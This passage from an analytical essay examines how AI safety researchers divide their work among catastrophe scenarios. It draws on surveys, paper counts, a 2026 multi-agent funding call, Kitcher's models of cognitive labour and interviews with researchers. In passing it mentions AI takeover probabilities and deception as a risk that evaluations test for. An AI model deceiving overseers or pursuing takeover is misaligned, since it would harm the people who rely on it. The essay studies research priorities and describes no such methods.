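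This comparison favours tractability as the explanation, because evaluators get quick results. Agent foundations also supports it, since this older topic lost its main supporter when progress seemed too slow. But neither case rules out path dependence in which scenarios researchers study. The fast-growing evaluations mostly test for deception, hacking skills and knowledge about weapons, which relate to misaligned takeover and misuse, the first scenarios to become prominent. Researchers have changed their methods several times in twenty years, far more than they have changed which catastrophes they study.

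To separate the effects of path dependence from those of tractability, we would need a scenario that became prominent late but is easy to study, or one that became prominent early but is hard to study. No existing scenario is a clear example of either. Path dependence is most convincing as an explanation of which scenarios people have described in detail, since ease of experiment hardly matters for that work. Tractability better explains the changes in technical research over the past few years, though path dependence may have added to an imbalance that would have existed anyway.

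Personal taste complicates both explanations. A reviewer of Critch's work guessed that, all else equal, an additional technical researcher would add more value by working on alignment, but thought it mattered more which topic the person found more interesting. Such a preference could come from the first book someone read about AI, or from a liking for problems with quick answers.

### The 2026 call for multi-agent research

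The $10 million funding call could show whether money can move researchers into a neglected subject. The Cooperative AI Foundation announced it with Google DeepMind, ARIA and the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, with support from Google.org, Google's charitable arm. It covers the risks from large numbers of AI agents deployed by different people or companies. The funders expect market forces to address some of these risks and want to pay for work on the rest. Applications closed on 8 August 2026, and the funders planned to announce their decisions in autumn.

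Projects last one to two years and can receive up to $300,000 in the lower tier or $1 million in the higher one. The $10 million would pay for ten projects at the higher limit or about 33 at the lower one. If a researcher costs $150,000 a year, it would support about 33 people for two years, three times the 11 in the September 2025 staff count.

By coincidence, this nearly matches the investment of $10 million over two years that O'Brien and colleagues asked specialists to imagine. They mostly agreed that it would lead to measurable progress on multi-agent safety. If they were right, useful results should start to appear in 2027 and 2028. If the subject is harder to make progress on than they thought, the grants will produce papers but few methods that others use, or will fund existing projects under a new name.

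Even before there are results, the number of good applications will help show what has been limiting the research. Many strong proposals that the funders couldn't afford would suggest that lack of money had been holding people back, while a shortage would suggest that the field lacks trained researchers or clear questions. In that case, more money alone probably wouldn't help much in the short run.

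The years after the grants end will provide better evidence about path dependence. If the new researchers stay, train students and win other funding, a single decision in 2026 will have changed the field's direction for years, and the earlier lack of multi-agent research could well have been an accident of history too. If most of them go back to studying single models, the earlier focus on those models probably had more lasting causes. A rise in multi-agent papers alone would not settle the question, because companies are deploying more agents every month and some of the growth would happen without the grants. The funding call would also provide little evidence about research on war, which is largely outside its subject.

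## Whether researchers contradict themselves

A researcher is inconsistent only if, by their own estimates of how likely each catastrophe is and how much each kind of work would help, they should be doing different work. Someone who puts the probability of war at 2% and studies interpretability may be wrong about war, but their choice is consistent with their beliefs.

Suppose a researcher gives war a 40% chance and misaligned takeover a 20% chance, and expects a year of their work to remove the same small fraction of either risk. A year on war would remove twice as much risk, so staying on takeover is inconsistent unless they have another reason. But if they have spent ten years in machine learning and would remove only a third as large a fraction of the war risk, takeover is the better choice.

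The definition also assumes that the person wants to prevent a catastrophe. An academic who studies adversarial robustness out of interest in the mathematics, and never claimed to be preventing a catastrophe, hasn't contradicted themselves.

### What averages can hide

Group figures can't show whether individual researchers' work matches their beliefs. If six researchers were each certain that a different one of the survey's six options would cause a catastrophe, and each worked only on that option, everyone's work would match their beliefs. The average probability would be 16.7% for every option, the same as if all six had no opinion. If they then swapped jobs so that each worked on an option they considered impossible, all six would be inconsistent, but the average probabilities and the division of effort would stay the same.

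Clarke and colleagues calculated how far apart the answers would be if respondents were split into six equal camps like these. For each option, a sixth of the answers would be 83.3 points above the mean and the rest would be 16.7 points below it. The mean absolute deviation (the average distance from the mean) would be about 28 points. If everyone agreed, it would be zero. The observed deviations ranged from 9 to 18 points across the options, and the deviation for "Superintelligence" was 13.

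The respondents were therefore somewhere between a third and two thirds of the way to complete polarisation. The averages came out nearly equal partly because respondents disagreed and partly because individuals spread their own probability over several scenarios. If respondents had split into six camps, each giving its favourite scenario 56% and the others about 9% each, the deviation would have been 13 points. The real split was less neat, but 77% of respondents gave at least one scenario a probability of 5% or less, and 51% did so for at least two. Unless those people think work on the unlikely scenarios would be unusually effective, their estimates give them reason to leave that work to others.

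### The people surveyed and the people who publish

The survey and the paper counts also cover different groups of people. The survey included governance researchers, and its list of organisations had no AI companies. The conference papers are almost entirely technical, and some involve company researchers. Google DeepMind is listed as an affiliation on 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Of the three organisations that led the most papers, only Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, is on the survey's list.

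Most of the papers have no known link to the safety field, and Karanam reports that existential risk was not among AI researchers' top ten worries. If an author has never estimated the chance of a war over AI, their work has no estimate to contradict.

This difference could explain much, but not all, of the gap on conflict. Even if all 45 papers on multi-agent safety were among the roughly 600 with a confirmed link to the field, they would make up only 7.5% of that group, half the 15% that respondents gave to war on average.

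The charge of inconsistency applies most clearly to the 75 survey respondents, because they did give probabilities. But the published results don't link each person's answers to what that person worked on.

### Why one person should specialise

Researchers who are unsure which catastrophe is coming usually still have no reason to divide their time among several. Suppose a researcher gives takeover 30% and each of the other five options 14%, and thinks they would be equally effective at working on any of them. Each month spent on takeover would remove about twice as much risk as a month on any other option. This would hold all year, because one person's work is too small to change the returns noticeably. Dividing the year in proportion to the probabilities would remove about 37% less risk than spending it all on takeover, even before counting the time it takes to learn six subjects.

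A field of a thousand people is large enough that assigning more of them to the same scenario brings diminishing returns. The field should therefore cover several scenarios, even if everyone has the same estimates and each person works on only one scenario.

Philosophers of science have studied how research choices that are reasonable for each individual can be bad for the group. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined chemists trying to find the structure of a molecule. They could use X-ray crystallography or build models by guesswork, and they all chose crystallography because they agreed it gave an individual the better chance. Only model-building would have worked, so they never found the structure, even though none of them had reasoned badly.

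He gave each method a chance of success that rises with the number of people using it, quickly at first and then more slowly:

chance of success with n people = p × (1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is the method's chance with unlimited staff, and k is how quickly it responds to added people. For simplicity he assumed that the two methods couldn't both succeed, so the community's chance is the sum of the two. With N chemists in total, the best number to put on the first method is

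n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

In an invented example with 100 chemists, p₁ is 0.6 for crystallography, p₂ is 0.3 for model-building and k is 0.05. If everyone uses crystallography, the chance of success is 60%. The best split, with 57 on crystallography and 43 on model-building, raises it to 83%. The same formula works for research on catastrophes if p is the probability of a scenario and the rest of the formula is the share of that scenario's risk that n people would remove.

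Kitcher also distinguished believing a theory from pursuing it. In the 1920s and 1930s, most geologists thought the forces needed to move continents were impossibly large. Alexander du Toit kept working on continental drift anyway, and the scientific community was better off for it. A safety researcher who thinks takeover is the most likely catastrophe can choose to study war because few others do. They would wrongly appear inconsistent in a survey that compared only the scenario they rate most likely with the one they study.

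### How a scenario can end up with nobody

Disagreement alone can leave a scenario unstudied. Suppose researchers split into three equal groups, which consider takeover, misuse and gradual loss of control most likely, respectively. Each group gives its top scenario 60%, war 20% and the other two 10% each. If everyone works on the scenario they consider most likely, nobody works on war, even though its average probability is 20%.

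Whether these researchers are inconsistent depends on how much they think the first person to study war would achieve. If that person would achieve a lot, someone in one of the crowded research areas should switch to studying war. But if research on war would make little progress until enough people worked on it, each of them can reasonably stay in their current area.

Career incentives can also keep researchers in their current area. Kitcher considered chemists who care only about winning a prize, which everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win. In the earlier example, they would split 72 to 28 between the two methods, because each person's chance of the prize falls as more people use the same method. The group's chance of success would be 81%, nearly as good as with the best split and far better than when everyone chose on merit.

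Greed stops helping when a method needs a critical mass of researchers. Suppose each method needs 30 people to reach its full chance of success, and a lone worker achieves almost nothing. If all 100 chemists work on crystallography, each has a 0.6% chance of the prize. On a curve proposed for this case, a chemist who left alone would have about a 0.1% chance, so nobody leaves. The community therefore keeps a 60% chance of success when it could have 90%.

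Ten chemists who left together would each have almost 0.8%. Kitcher therefore saw a use for laboratory directors who can take their whole group into a new subject. A grant programme might have the same effect if it pays several teams to start at once, as the 2026 call for multi-agent research could.

If 100 chemists work on crystallography, one who cared only about the community's success would leave even if no one else did, because one fewer person makes no difference. A safety researcher who cares only about reducing risk, and who agrees that their own subject is saturated, has less excuse for staying than one who needs publications to keep a job.

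Scientific rewards probably don't spread researchers across catastrophe scenarios as they do across rival methods. Michael Strevens argued in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) that science benefits from giving credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, because this helps distribute researchers efficiently among research programmes. But when a catastrophe such as a war doesn't happen, nobody can tell who should get credit for preventing it. AI safety researchers get credit for papers and methods, so competition for credit is more likely to spread them across publishable topics than across scenarios.

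The rule has a drawback even where it works. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) argues that it systematically discourages researchers from repeating earlier studies. That may be one reason interpretability researchers produce so many new methods, although specialists rated checking the existing ones as more promising.

### Following others

Some researchers may not have compared the scenarios for themselves. Four people interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* thought many in AI safety don't think independently enough and adopt the views of a few leaders. One of them, Ole Jorgensen, suspected that people often defer without realising it. Someone who takes both their probabilities and their research topic from the same leader, such as Bostrom or Christiano, is consistent, but if the leaders are wrong, a large part of the field will be wrong in the same way.

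How much this harms a field is unclear. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) simulated scientists exploring a landscape in which each location was a research approach and its height was the importance of what the approach would reveal. "Followers" preferred approaches that others had tried, and "mavericks" avoided them. Groups of followers did worse than scientists who ignored one another, and groups of mavericks did far better than either. Adding mavericks to a group of followers also made the followers more productive.

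Part of that result came from a programming error. *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson, 2015) reports mistakes in the code for two of the three strategies. For example, the simulated scientists who worked independently stood still 98% of the time in unpromising areas, although under the published rule they should have kept walking. Simulated scientists who just walked in straight lines found both peaks of the landscape in 1,855 steps on average, compared with 6,075 for the original independent ones.

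Alexander and colleagues accepted that dividing labour has obvious benefits, such as less repetition and better use of different talents, but denied that the simulation had shown any further advantage. Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, also thought the model implausible, but built an alternative in which explorers and followers help each other under certain conditions. AI safety may well need more people who try approaches others haven't, but these simulations are weak evidence for that.

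### What researchers say about their own choices

The best test is a researcher who has published both their probabilities and how their work relates to them, as Paul Christiano did in 2023. He estimated a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI: 22% for AI takeover, 9% for mass death from other causes, such as a more destructive war, and 15% for other failures, such as a permanent dystopia. He wrote that only one of his guesses really related to his day job, a 15% chance that AI systems built by humans would take over, which is about a third of the total risk. The other 7 points of takeover risk came from systems that AI would build later.

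That doesn't make him inconsistent. He thought the chance of takeover by human-built systems would be about 50% if nobody tried to avoid it, so he expected people's efforts to remove 35 percentage points of risk. Those efforts include what companies would do anyway, so the figure doesn't show how much one more researcher would achieve, but it is a reason to think that work can reduce the risk. One commenter suggested that working on the risk of society "going crazy" after powerful AI might be a great opportunity, since that risk seemed about as large as takeover and much more neglected. Someone objected in another comment that it would probably be much harder to influence, because it would come later, when superhuman AI labour was already available.

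Christiano also warned that he might put the same probability at 33% one day and 66% the next. A mismatch smaller than that variation can't show a contradiction. The same caution applies to the 2020 respondents, most of whom had little confidence in their estimates.

The interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* come closest to testing several researchers for contradictions, because the interviewer asked which catastrophe was most likely and which research or other activity was most useful. In several cases the answers fit together well. Nora Belrose worried most about extreme inequality and favoured open-source AI, which she thought would keep elites from controlling the technology. Evan Hubinger considered deception the main danger to test for and thought that only interpretability could rule it out completely. Gillian Hadfield feared AI systems that can't follow society's rules, and was running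 experiments on whether AI agents can learn them.

Hadfield's is the only one of these cases where the write-up describes the person's current work. The standard questions didn't cover whether people's research matched their main worry, and someone who discusses both in one conversation has an obvious reason to make the answers agree.

Other interviewees didn't base their priorities on the probability of a particular future. Two of them thought that researchers should focus on the possibility that human-level AI will resemble today's language models, however likely that is, because researchers can study those models now. The two interviewees compared this to watching out for an oncoming truck even though heart disease is more likely to kill you. Richard Ngo mostly tried not to invent explanations of how his preferred research would prevent a catastrophe, because he thought discoveries tend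 to help in ways nobody predicted. If he is right, his choice of research can't contradict his view of which scenario is most likely.

The most direct accusation came from Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development. She thought AI safety researchers unconsciously wanted the solution to be technical, and had persuaded themselves that the best way to save the world was "the work that I also happen to find fun and interesting". She was inferring other people's motives, and her own work gives her an incentive to think that technical researchers undervalue public campaigning.

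Even if she is right, these researchers would still be consistent. Someone who enjoys interpretability and has come to believe that it is the most useful thing they can do is acting on their beliefs. The fault would be in how they formed those beliefs, which comparing their probabilities with their work wouldn't reveal.

No known survey has asked safety researchers where a year of their own work would reduce the risk most, whether they are doing that work and, if not, why. Some might name an obstacle, such as a lack of funding or training. A researcher who faced no such obstacle and simply preferred a subject they thought less useful would be inconsistent if their aim was to reduce the risk. The summit attendees who wanted more work on AI-enabled human takeover didn't necessarily think they should do it themselves.
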